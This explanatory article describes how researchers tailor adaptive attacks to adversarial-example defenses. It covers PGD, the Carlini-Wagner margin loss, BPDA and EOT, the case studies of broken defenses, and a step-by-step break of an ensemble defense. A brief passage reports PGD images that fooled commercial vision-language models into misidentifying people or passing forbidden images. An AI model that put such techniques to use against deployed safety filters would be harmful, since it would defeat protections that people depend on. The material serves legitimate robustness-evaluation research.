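# How to tailor an attack to a specific defense against adversarial examples

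## Adversarial examples, defenses and the standard attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to see, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues noticed the effect in 2013. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. A defense is any method meant to make a model resist adversarial examples. Researchers built hundreds of defended models in the decade after that discovery.

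Researchers usually test a defense by attacking it. A handful of standard attacks exist as ready-made code, but a defense can withstand all of them and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of how that defense works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) built adaptive attacks on a range of published defenses and kept each attack as close as they could to plain gradient descent with a suitable loss. Adaptive attacks are mostly standard attacks with one or two parts replaced, so it helps to know the parts of the standard attacks.

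### What a classifier computes

To a classifier, an image x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and color channel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes and a common test bed for defenses, has images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network turns that list into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, written Zᵢ(x) for class i. A function called softmax then converts logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

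p(i | x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an image x whose correct class is y. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to y. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Both need the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each weight or pixel value being adjusted.

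An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong class t, chosen in advance. Attack papers therefore tend to report targeted results, while defense papers tend to report untargeted ones because untargeted attacks are harder to defend against.

### The budget, the attacker's knowledge and robust accuracy

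The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual one on CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it evenly, in which case each value moves by a little over 2 brightness steps.

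Real attackers do not follow such rules. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this setting "highly limited" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend it because it is precise enough to measure and because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

The attacks described below are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the entire defense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that the attacker knows the distribution of any random numbers the defense draws when it runs, but not the particular values drawn. The white-box assumption comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The attacker's goal, budget and knowledge together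 make up the threat model, and claims about a defense can't be tested unless its threat model is stated.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly both unchanged and under every change within the budget. Evaluators can't try every change, so they run some strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better attack can lower it. Robust accuracy can also be much lower than ordinary accuracy. The paper's standard CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0% at a budget of 8/255.

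### Projected gradient descent

The main attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the standard test. For an ℓ∞ budget, it runs as follows, where x is the clean image and x′ is the working copy.

1. Start x′ at a random point within ε of x.
2. Run the model on x′ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x′.
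3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient and move every value by a fixed step α: x′ ← x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)).
4. Project: clip each value of x′ back to within ε of its original, and to the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If the label is still correct, start again from another random point.

For an ℓ2 budget, step 3 divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and step 4 shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer. The procedure is called "descent" although it raises the loss, because it is descent on the negative of the loss. Its simpler predecessor, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

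A toy model with two inputs, a and b, shows how one signed gradient step works. Its score is s = 2a − 3b + 0.5, and it predicts the true class when s is positive. At (0.5, 0.4), s = 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the prediction is correct. With −s as the loss, the gradient is (−2, 3). The attack moves each input by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, which lowers a and raises b, giving (0.4, 0.5). There, s = 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.2, so the prediction is now wrong.

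The score fell by 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Both inputs moved by the full step and contributed to the fall. An image has thousands of inputs that can contribute this way, which is part of why invisible changes can add up to a wrong label. If the budget is also 0.1, a second step would land on (0.3, 0.6), and the projection would bring the point back to (0.4, 0.5). With a budget of 0.05, the lowest score any attack can reach is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so no attack can succeed and the input is truly robust.

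A defended network's measured accuracy depends on how many steps and restarts of PGD the attacker runs. Mądry and colleagues tested a defended CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. On a defended network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one run of 40 PGD steps left 93.2% accuracy, while 20 restarts of 100 steps left 89.3%. The weaker attack made the same network look nearly four points more robust.

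### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the maximum size of the change to the input and searches for the highest loss within that limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) instead searches for the smallest change δ that produces the wrong label.

minimize ‖δ‖ such that x + δ gets label t and stays a valid image

In the toy model one can read off the answer. The gradient of s has length √13, about 3.61, so the decision boundary lies 0.3 / 3.61 ≈ 0.083 away in ℓ2 distance. For a deep network no such formula exists, and the condition "gets label t" is useless to gradient descent, because a label does not change gradually. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a function f that is zero or less when the target class wins, and added it to the distance as a penalty with weight c. Their ℓ2 attack solves

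minimize ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

They tried seven candidates for f. The best and worst differed by a factor of three in the size of the changes they led to, and cross-entropy, then the usual choice, did worst. They settled on what is now the standard margin loss:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner part is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If these are 9 and 4, f is 5, and descent reduces the gap. With κ = 0, f stops changing once the target's logit matches the largest other logit, and from then on only the distance term acts, pulling the image back towards the original. With a larger κ, f keeps decreasing until the target leads by κ, so κ sets how confidently the model misclassifies the image. Adversarial examples that are misclassified more confidently transfer better to other models. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all of them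 transferred once κ reached about 20.

The margin loss uses logits because they change at a roughly even rate between a clean image and an adversarial example. In Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the gradient through softmax is about 2⁻²⁰ on average near a clean image and rises to about 2⁻¹ close to an adversarial example, so no single weight c suits both.

If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image hardly changes; on MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. The attacker therefore searches for the smallest c that works. When comparing their losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimization steps in each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. To keep pixels valid without clipping, they wrote the new image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between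 0 and 1, and optimized w without constraints.

The output is a distance, which can easily be converted into robust accuracy by counting an image as broken if the distance found is within ε. The loss can also be used with a different search method. Mądry and colleagues used the margin loss in PGD and measured 46.8% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 network after 30 steps, against 45.8% with cross-entropy after 20. The choice of loss made little difference on this network, whose gradients are usable.

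### The families of defense

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on the training images during training and teaches the network to classify the results correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a min-max problem, in which training seeks the weights that minimize the average, over images, of the highest loss an attacker can reach within the budget. Preprocessing defenses transform the input before classification. Among them, purification defenses try to remove the perturbation and restore something like the clean image. Randomized defenses use new random numbers on each run, in the input or inside the network, so that an attacker cannot know the exact computation in advance. Ensembles combine the outputs of several models in the hope that one perturbation will not fool them all. Detectors reject inputs that look adversarial rather than trying to correct their labels. Many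 published defenses combine two or three of these methods.

Adversarial training has a clearly better record than other defenses, but after years of work that record is still modest. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that even on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes of small images, the most robust model on the leaderboard keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. The 98 models on that list average 53.44% under attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this kind of bounded robustness a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and add that many evaluations of defenses still lack rigor.

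The older attacks also still work outside the laboratory. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD against publicly available image encoders and tested the resulting images on commercial vision-language models without access to their weights. In hundreds of attempts to make six such models mistake one person for another or let through forbidden images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

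### When a standard attack fails

If accuracy stays high when PGD is run against a new defense, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, as with the toy input at a budget of 0.05, or the search may have missed one. We can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

The second case is common and is called gradient masking, in which a defense's gradients are missing or misleading, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. For example, suppose we replace the toy model's score s with a function that outputs 1 when s is positive and 0 otherwise. The labels don't change, so (0.4, 0.5) is still an adversarial example. But the output is now flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero there and PGD has no direction to move in.

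Defensive distillation did much the same thing by accident. It trains a network with the logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, and then runs the network without the division. The network learns to compensate with larger logits. Carlini and Wagner found that their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482 with T = 100. Softmax on numbers that large gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the other probabilities, along with the gradients, round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In the original evaluation on MNIST, raising T from 1 to 100 disabled an earlier attack in this way, cutting its success rate from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack takes its gradient from the logits instead, and it succeeded on every image. They also found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the distance between images and their adversarial examples.

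Other sources of masking need other repairs, such as replacing a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation (BPDA) or averaging gradients over many random draws (EOT). The attacker may use any such device during the search, which doesn't have to run on the real defense. But the complete, unmodified defense must get the resulting inputs wrong with its preprocessing, randomness and detector all switched on, and the inputs must stay within the budget its authors claimed, in the norm they named. If they claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues count only examples within 1.5 as a break. Examples under another norm may be worth publishing, but they don't refute the claim. Accuracy doesn't have to fall to zero either, and Tramèr and colleagues set out only to bring it substantially below the published figure. The attacker needs just one working method, whereas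 the defender, as Athalye and colleagues observe, has to show that no attack can succeed.

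## How the method grew out of defenses broken between 2017 and 2020

Researchers learned to find an attack that works against a specific defense mostly by breaking published defenses in batches. Three papers that did this, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, shaped the method, and a fourth set out joint guidelines in 2019. Nicholas Carlini, first at the University of California, Berkeley, and then at Google, co-wrote all four, so the method reflects the habits of a small, overlapping group of people.

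### 2017: a new loss for each detector

By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on this approach against attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

Carlini and Wagner ran their earlier attack unchanged, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and six of the ten detectors turned out to be much weaker than their authors had believed. Some of the original papers had relied on weaker attacks such as FGSM for their tests. One detector caught 99% of the examples from such attacks, but the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of those from the stronger attack and also rejected 28% of clean images.

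An attacker with full knowledge beat all ten detectors. The image now had to get a wrong label and also pass the detector, so for each detector Carlini and Wagner wrote a new loss that covered both conditions. They found that the most obvious loss often makes a defense look much stronger than it is. That loss varies by orders of magnitude, so no single weight c suits it, the same problem that had led them to use logits in their earlier attack. A detector that switches off neurons at random still caught 60% of the examples made with their first loss, while a better loss succeeded 98% of the time.

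Carlini and Wagner measured success by how much larger the change to the image had to be with the detector in place. Five detectors made no difference, three made a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. They did not consider the random detector completely broken, because on CIFAR-10 it made the necessary change about five times larger, though the change was still invisible.

Carlini and Wagner then recommended using a strong iterative attack, showing that an informed attacker fails, reporting how many attacks the detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of clean images, and testing on more than MNIST. Most of the seven papers had done none of these. The advice to go beyond MNIST came from one detector that had relied on the empty border around the digits, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in clean images and slightly above zero in attacked ones. This difference disappeared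 on CIFAR-10.

### 2018: three ways to lose the gradient

An attack needs a usable gradient as well as a good loss. As defense authors began routinely testing against PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, new defenses appeared that withstood both. At ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, nine defenses claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the defense's design rather than from what a network learns in training. They identified three kinds and matched an attack technique to each.

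Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding pixel values or compressing an image as a JPEG leaves no useful derivative, and numerical instability can do the same damage by accident. The matching technique is BPDA, which runs the real component forward and a differentiable stand-in backward. Suppose a preprocessor g cleans up the image before the classifier f sees it, and g(x) is close to x. The attacker can then treat g as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

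∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The result is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use fresh random numbers on every run. A gradient computed on one run describes only that run. With EOT, the attacker averages over many draws of the random transformation t, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

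∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long computations, such as a purification loop that adjusts the image repeatedly before classification. Each pass multiplies the gradient by some factor, so 100 passes that each halve it shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰, and 100 that each double it enlarge it by as much. The attacker avoids this through reparameterization, which means finding a differentiable function h whose outputs the purification loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z instead of pixels, using the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier, without differentiating the loop.

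In practice, this matching did not always work. Two of the seven defenses had vanishing or exploding gradients, and reparameterization broke neither of them as built. Against one, it produced images that would have beaten an ideal version of the defense, but the real purification step was imprecise and changed the images enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against both instead. It succeeded only 45% of the time against the imprecise defense, so the paper counts six complete breaks and one partial one. Later summaries sometimes omit this distinction. Zhang and colleagues, for example, write that the attacks circumvented all seven.

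The two defenses that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below the claimed levels.

The 2018 paper also lists symptoms of masking that an evaluator can check for:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one
- an attack without access to the gradient beats one with access
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none
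- a larger budget does not bring more success
- an unlimited budget does not bring complete success

In each case, an attacker with more power does no better than one with less, or even does worse. This suggests that the search for adversarial examples is failing, since the stronger attacker could always have copied the weaker one.

One of the six complete breaks later had to be corrected. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) report in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the 2018 attack was tested on a faulty implementation of the defense, which lacked the averaging over many runs that the original paper prescribes. The published attack mostly failed on a correct implementation, but a new attack with BPDA cut accuracy to 0.1%. The conclusion that the defense was broken was therefore correct, but for more than two years it had been based on a faulty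 test. The error was found only because both sides had released their code.

### 2019: joint guidelines

The guidelines grew out of a talk Carlini gave at ICML 2018, another large machine-learning conference. He wrote up his advice in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) and later added a notice sending readers to the joint paper that replaced it. That paper had nine authors from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. They included Mądry, whose adversarial training had held up in the 2018 round, so the advice came from both attackers and defense builders.

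Carlini and colleagues explain that ready-made attacks can fail against a new defense because researchers developed and tuned them on earlier ones. An evaluator should work out why the new defense might stop an existing attack and then change the attack accordingly. They also drop the 2017 test against an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner had included that test only to show how weak some detectors were. In the guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask other researchers not to cite the 2017 paper as support for testing only against such an attacker.

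Much of the document is a checklist, sorted by how badly each mistake damages a result. One check is to run the attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image solid gray. If the defense still scores above chance, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. Doubling the number of attack steps should not change the result; if it does, the attack had not finished. Evaluators should also combine attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, robust accuracy is 0%, although each attack alone would suggest 50%. Anyone who writes a new attack should first test it on a model known to be weak, because it is easy to write an attack that doesn't work on any model.

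The authors call the checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time, including Mądry's, did not satisfy them all. The first entry under severe flaws is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. The authors also wanted more outside testing, since they counted only one paper that re-examined old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

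### 2020: thirteen defenses and no new tools

Defense authors increasingly tested their work against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These figures appear to describe the defenses in the three attack papers, about ten in each, and they depend on what counts as adaptive. Athalye and colleagues wrote that all nine defenses they examined came with an argument for robustness to adaptive attacks, which is hard to reconcile with one third. The 2020 paper's case studies mention three defenses out of thirteen with no explicit adaptive analysis. The trend is still clear, and releasing code also became more common. Code was available for three of the ten detectors in 2017, four of the nine defenses in 2018, and all thirteen in 2020, counting authors who shared it on request. The habit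 of adaptive testing did not carry over to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most defenses are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks.

The attacks still broke all thirteen defenses. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says the work took the four authors two months. In 2018 the attackers had needed new techniques, but this time they used only well-known tools, which the defense authors also had but had not used well.

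This happened partly because authors reused old attacks as templates. An attack tailored to one defense is just a standard attack when used against another. The evaluation of one randomized preprocessing defense, for example, used BPDA, which had broken similar defenses before, but did not average over the randomness at each step. Tramèr and colleagues make the general point in an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", which holds that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust, so surviving an existing attack is little more than a sanity check.

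They suspect that attack papers, including their own, were partly to blame. Those papers usually showed only the final, successful attack. Readers could copy it but could not see how its authors had found it or which attempts had failed. So the 2020 paper describes the work on each defense from the first reading, through early guesses and failed experiments, to the attack that worked, and ends each case with exercises.

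The case studies also led to the general rule that attacks should be simple. Each of the thirteen attacks was simpler than any adaptive attack tried in the defense's original paper. A simple attack has fewer places for mistakes, so when it fails, the attacker can find the cause and fix it. This rule covers six narrower themes, and the table shows how many of the thirteen defenses Tramèr and colleagues list under each.

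| Theme | In plain words | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Strive for simplicity (the general rule) | Start with gradient descent on a suitable loss, and add a part only when something simpler has failed. | all 13 |
| Attack the full defense | If gradients can flow through the whole defense, or a close copy of it, attack all of it at once, preprocessing included. Avoid extra loss terms. | 7 |
| Target the important parts | Find the one or two components that the defense depends on, and aim at those. | 6 |
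| Adapt the objective | Pick a goal that is easier to optimize, such as trying each wrong class in turn or imitating the internal features of a clean image from another class. | 6 |
| Keep the loss consistent | Use a loss for which a better value always means an attack closer to success. | 5 |
| Try other search methods | Adjust the number of steps and restarts. If gradients mislead, use an attack that needs only the model's scores or labels. | 5 |
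| Train against a strong attack | If a defense includes adversarial training, generate the training examples with an attack that works on that defense. | 3 |

Tramèr and colleagues list both attacking the full defense and targeting its important parts for four of the defenses. The two can apply together, though they sound like opposites, because a defense may contain one step that the attack has to include and another that it can ignore.

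An inconsistent loss represents the wrong goal, so an attack that uses it may fail even with a perfect search. For example, an attack may try to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If the true class's score rises by the same amount, the loss improves but the label stays the same. The problem with c in 2017 was different because the loss represented the right goal, but gradient descent could not reach it.

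The theme about training had a precedent in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues found that a defense combined with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was too weak to find the real adversarial examples, so the network didn't learn to resist them.

No theme applies to more than seven of the thirteen defenses, and the authors do not treat any theme as a strict rule. Against one ensemble, they knowingly used an inconsistent loss because it was the simplest thing to try, and the attack cut accuracy to 1.5%.

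### How far thirteen defenses can speak for the rest

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses that had passed peer review at one of the field's three large conferences, ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, and that each illustrated a distinct idea. Where two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept one. They report results for every defense they first selected, so they did not drop any that proved hard to break. They also did not pick only easy targets, since they expected one of the thirteen to survive. The defenses' own authors confirmed the results in twelve cases.

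This selection shows that many different ideas can fail, but we can't use it to estimate what share of all defenses would fail. Thirteen is few compared with the several hundred defense papers mentioned in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2019), and the thirteen aren't a random sample. Twelve protect image classifiers and one protects speech recognition. The 2018 round is closer to a census because it included every defense of a certain type at one conference, but it covers only one year.

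The total had grown by 2025, when *AutoAdvExBench* counted over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Most of the several hundred defenses still have no published break, but few papers re-examine old defenses, so this may only mean that nobody has tried to break them.

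## Reading a defense and choosing the first attack

Before changing a standard attack, an attacker needs to know what the defense computes and why the attacks in its paper failed. For all thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues studied the source code and wrote down hypotheses before they built an attack. One of the thirteen, an ensemble with a published accuracy of 48%, is a good worked example because better settings and a second kind of attack were enough to reduce its accuracy to 0%.

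### Writing down what the defense does

Before the attack begins, the released code has to run and reproduce the published accuracy on clean images. This can take longer than the attack. *AutoAdvExBench* began with 211 defense papers that had public code, but the code ran for only 46 of them after a few hours' work on each. Defenses without code take even longer. Carlini and colleagues report that re-implementing the defenses of the 2018 round took five times as long as evaluating them.

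The attacker then writes the inference procedure, meaning everything that happens between the input and the returned label, as a few lines of pseudocode. Training stays out, because it matters only through the weights it produces. That often removes most of a defense. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three small networks together in the hope that one perturbation would not fool all of them. Each network should give the true class its highest probability, but the three should spread the rest over different wrong classes. To measure this, Pang and colleagues treat each network's wrong-class probabilities as a vector, scale it to length 1, and compute the squared volume V² that the three vectors span. V² is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if two of them coincide. Training minimizes

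(sum of the three cross-entropy losses) − α · H(p) − β · log V²

where p is the average of the three predictions and H is its entropy, which grows as p becomes less certain. None of this runs at inference. All that remains is:

```
p1, p2, p3 = class probabilities from networks 1, 2, 3 on x
p = (p1 + p2 + p3) / 3
return the class with the largest entry in p
```

One more line defines success. For this ensemble, an attack succeeds if every value of x′ lies within 0.01 of the original and between 0 and 1, and the returned class is wrong. Other defenses need a different definition. With a detector, the input must also get past the detector. With a majority vote among three networks, fooling two is enough. With a randomized defense, the definition has to include how often the input must fool the model. One generative classifier among the thirteen misclassified unchanged test images 5 to 10% of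 the time, so repeatedly submitting the same clean image would eventually count as a successful attack if one error were enough.

The next step is to list the defense's components and mark each one that has no gradient, draws random numbers or can reject an input. In the generative classifier, the ten random draws per class and the detector get marks. The ensemble gets none, because it consists of three ordinary networks and an average. Gradients should therefore flow through it, and if PGD fails, the most likely cause is how PGD was run.

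The last thing to write down is a list of hypotheses about why the original attack failed, each with the quickest experiment that could confirm it. Changing a step size takes minutes, so that test comes before writing a new loss.

### Why the code is a better guide than the theory

An attacker needs to know what a defense computes at inference, and can usually skip the theory behind it. The generative classifier came with the theory of variational autoencoders, which are models that learn to reconstruct inputs from a compressed form. Its code is a short loop that computes four scores for each random draw and combines them into one logit per class. Another defense came with many proofs about its training loss, but at inference it computes features and returns the class whose fixed target point is nearest to them.

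The code also shows what the original evaluation did. Mixup Inference is a defense that blends each input with other images before classifying it. Its paper describes the adaptive attack in two incompatible ways. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code implemented the weaker one, which averaged several finished adversarial examples when it should have averaged the gradient at every step. Carlini and colleagues treat code as the definitive reference because eight conference pages rarely have room for every detail. Reading the code can also reveal bugs.

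In *AutoAdvExBench*, giving AI agents a defense's paper did not help them break the defense and sometimes made them do worse. This is weak evidence about human attackers, because the agents usually got stuck before a description of the defense could have helped. The paper still gives the claimed budget, the claimed accuracy and, usually, the settings of the original attacks, which were the main clue in the case of the ensemble.

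### Plain PGD on the whole defense

The first attack should be PGD on the complete defense as described in the pseudocode, including preprocessing, with enough steps to converge. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 steps to be enough, though some models have needed a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

A standard attack on the whole defense is sometimes enough. One of the thirteen defenses compresses images with a Fourier-type transform and had a reported accuracy of over 75% on MNIST against changes to 55 pixels. The original tests used adversarial images made against the classifier without the transform. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing Carlini-Wagner attack, unmodified, on the transform and classifier together, which was easy because every step of the transform has a gradient. The attack changed a median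 of 14.8 pixels per image, compared with about 15 on an undefended model.

The way plain PGD fails can help you choose the next attack. One defense keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. PGD failed against it even with 400 steps, and the loss jumped up and down during the attack. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the two leading logits around a clean image and saw flat stretches broken by sudden jumps, all within changes of 0.1%. Because the gradient described only one tiny stretch at a time, they averaged it over a wider neighborhood, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

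A complicated attack is harder to diagnose when it fails. One of the thirteen defenses, a speech-recognition detector, had already been tested with an adaptive attack that looked almost right to Tramèr and colleagues. But the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the change to the audio, so the attack itself was broken. It was probably built on a program that keeps tightening the distortion limit as it searches, but without the attack's code they could only guess at the fault. They wrote their own version with one weight for both parts of the loss, planning to add a second weight if that failed, and it succeeded on every input.

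### The ensemble, from 48% to 0%

Pang and colleagues tested their ensemble with many attacks, including PGD and two similar attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD started from the clean image instead of a random point, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) adds a running average of past gradients. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, the ensemble kept 46.6% accuracy under BIM, 48.4% under PGD and 52.1% under MIM. Without the diversity term, the same kind of ensemble kept 23.4% under PGD.

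The three attacks follow nearly the same path, with the same number and size of steps, so whatever stops one will probably stop the others. Their similar results therefore add little confirmation. Replacing two of them with a different kind of attack would have been better.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed two oddities in the results. First, the ensemble appeared more robust than adversarially trained networks at ε = 0.02. This clue was weaker than it looked, because they compared the ensemble's 30.4% under PGD with the adversarially trained networks' 27.8% under BIM. The ensemble leads 31.0% to 27.8% when BIM is used on both, but trails 30.4% to 32.8% when PGD is used on both. Second, BIM tended to beat PGD, although PGD's random start normally helps.

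The settings may explain that. All three attacks took 10 steps of size ε/10, for a total distance of ε. A pixel value that starts at the clean image can therefore reach the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. If a random start places it at −0.5ε, it can get no further than +0.5ε. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had not converged, so they took the released code and weights and changed the settings one after another.

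| Hypothesis | Test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| (published PGD result) | 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| The steps are too small | Triple the step size | 26% |
| There are too few steps | Take 50 steps | 20% |
| There are still too few | Take 250 steps | 10% |
| Some random starts are unlucky | Attack each image three times | 7% |
| PGD takes a bad route on the remaining images | Use a boundary-following attack | 5% |
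| One run of that attack may be unlucky too | Repeat it on the remaining images | 0% |

Nearly half of the claimed accuracy depended on the step size. Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, so it had converged by then. The attacks that lowered accuracy to 7% used tools that Pang and colleagues already had, but the boundary-following attack appeared only after their paper.

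In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with automatic checks and found that the loss was still improving on every image after 10 steps. With 100 steps, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. They used only 100 images and list a budget of 0.031 rather than 0.01, so their result does not show that PGD alone would have reached 0% at the smaller budget. They also ran two self-adjusting versions of PGD from Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), and both reached 0% without manual tuning of the step size.

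### Following the boundary

The attack that finished off the ensemble comes from Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, and usually goes by the name Brendel-Bethge attack. PGD starts near the clean image and moves outward. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts far away, at an image the model already gets wrong, and moves inward along the decision boundary:

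1. Pick a misclassified starting point, such as the nearest image that the model assigns to another class.
2. Search the line between that point and the clean image x by repeated halving, up to 10 times, for a point z on the boundary.
3. Compute the gradient b of the difference between the true class's logit and its rival's. At the boundary, b is perpendicular to it.
4. Find the step δ that brings z closest to x without leaving the boundary: minimize ‖x − z − δ‖ such that b · δ = c and ‖δ‖² ≤ r, with all pixels valid. Here c is the value that would put z exactly on the boundary if the boundary were flat, and r limits the step to a region where that is roughly true.
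5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. The result breaks the defense if its distance from x ends up within ε.

In the toy model with score s = 2a − 3b + 0.5 and clean input (0.5, 0.4), the attack could start at (0.1, 0.4), where s = −0.5. Repeatedly halving the segment between these two points leads to (0.35, 0.4), where s = 0, at a distance of 0.15 from the clean input. Moving along the boundary from there reaches (0.454, 0.469), the boundary point closest to the clean input, at a distance of 0.083.

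This route helps because gradients tend to be more reliable near the boundary than around a clean image. Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with PGD on two of Mądry's adversarially trained networks. On MNIST at ε = 0.33, their attack reduced accuracy to 49.1% and PGD to 60.1%, but on CIFAR-10 the two were practically equal, at 57.0% and 57.1%. Their attack is also easier to tune. A hundredfold change in r made it less than 15% worse, while a tenfold change in the equivalent setting made the Carlini-Wagner attack almost 50% worse. It still benefits from repeated runs, and it cannot work if the defense has no usable gradient at the boundary.

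To attack the ensemble, Tramèr and colleagues generated starting points using PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.15, fifteen times the limit, and then used 20 boundary steps to shrink the perturbations.

### From the finding to the next tactic

Pintor and colleagues propose an order for diagnosing a failed attack. Before the full run, the attacker uses about ten images to check whether the gradient exists and is not zero, and whether the loss stays stable when tiny random noise is added to the image. After the run, the attacker checks whether the search found an adversarial example and then discarded it, whether the loss was still improving at the end, and whether the attack beat a simplified copy of the defense but not the real one. If none of these explains the failure, the final check is the unlimited-budget test from the 2018 list of symptoms.

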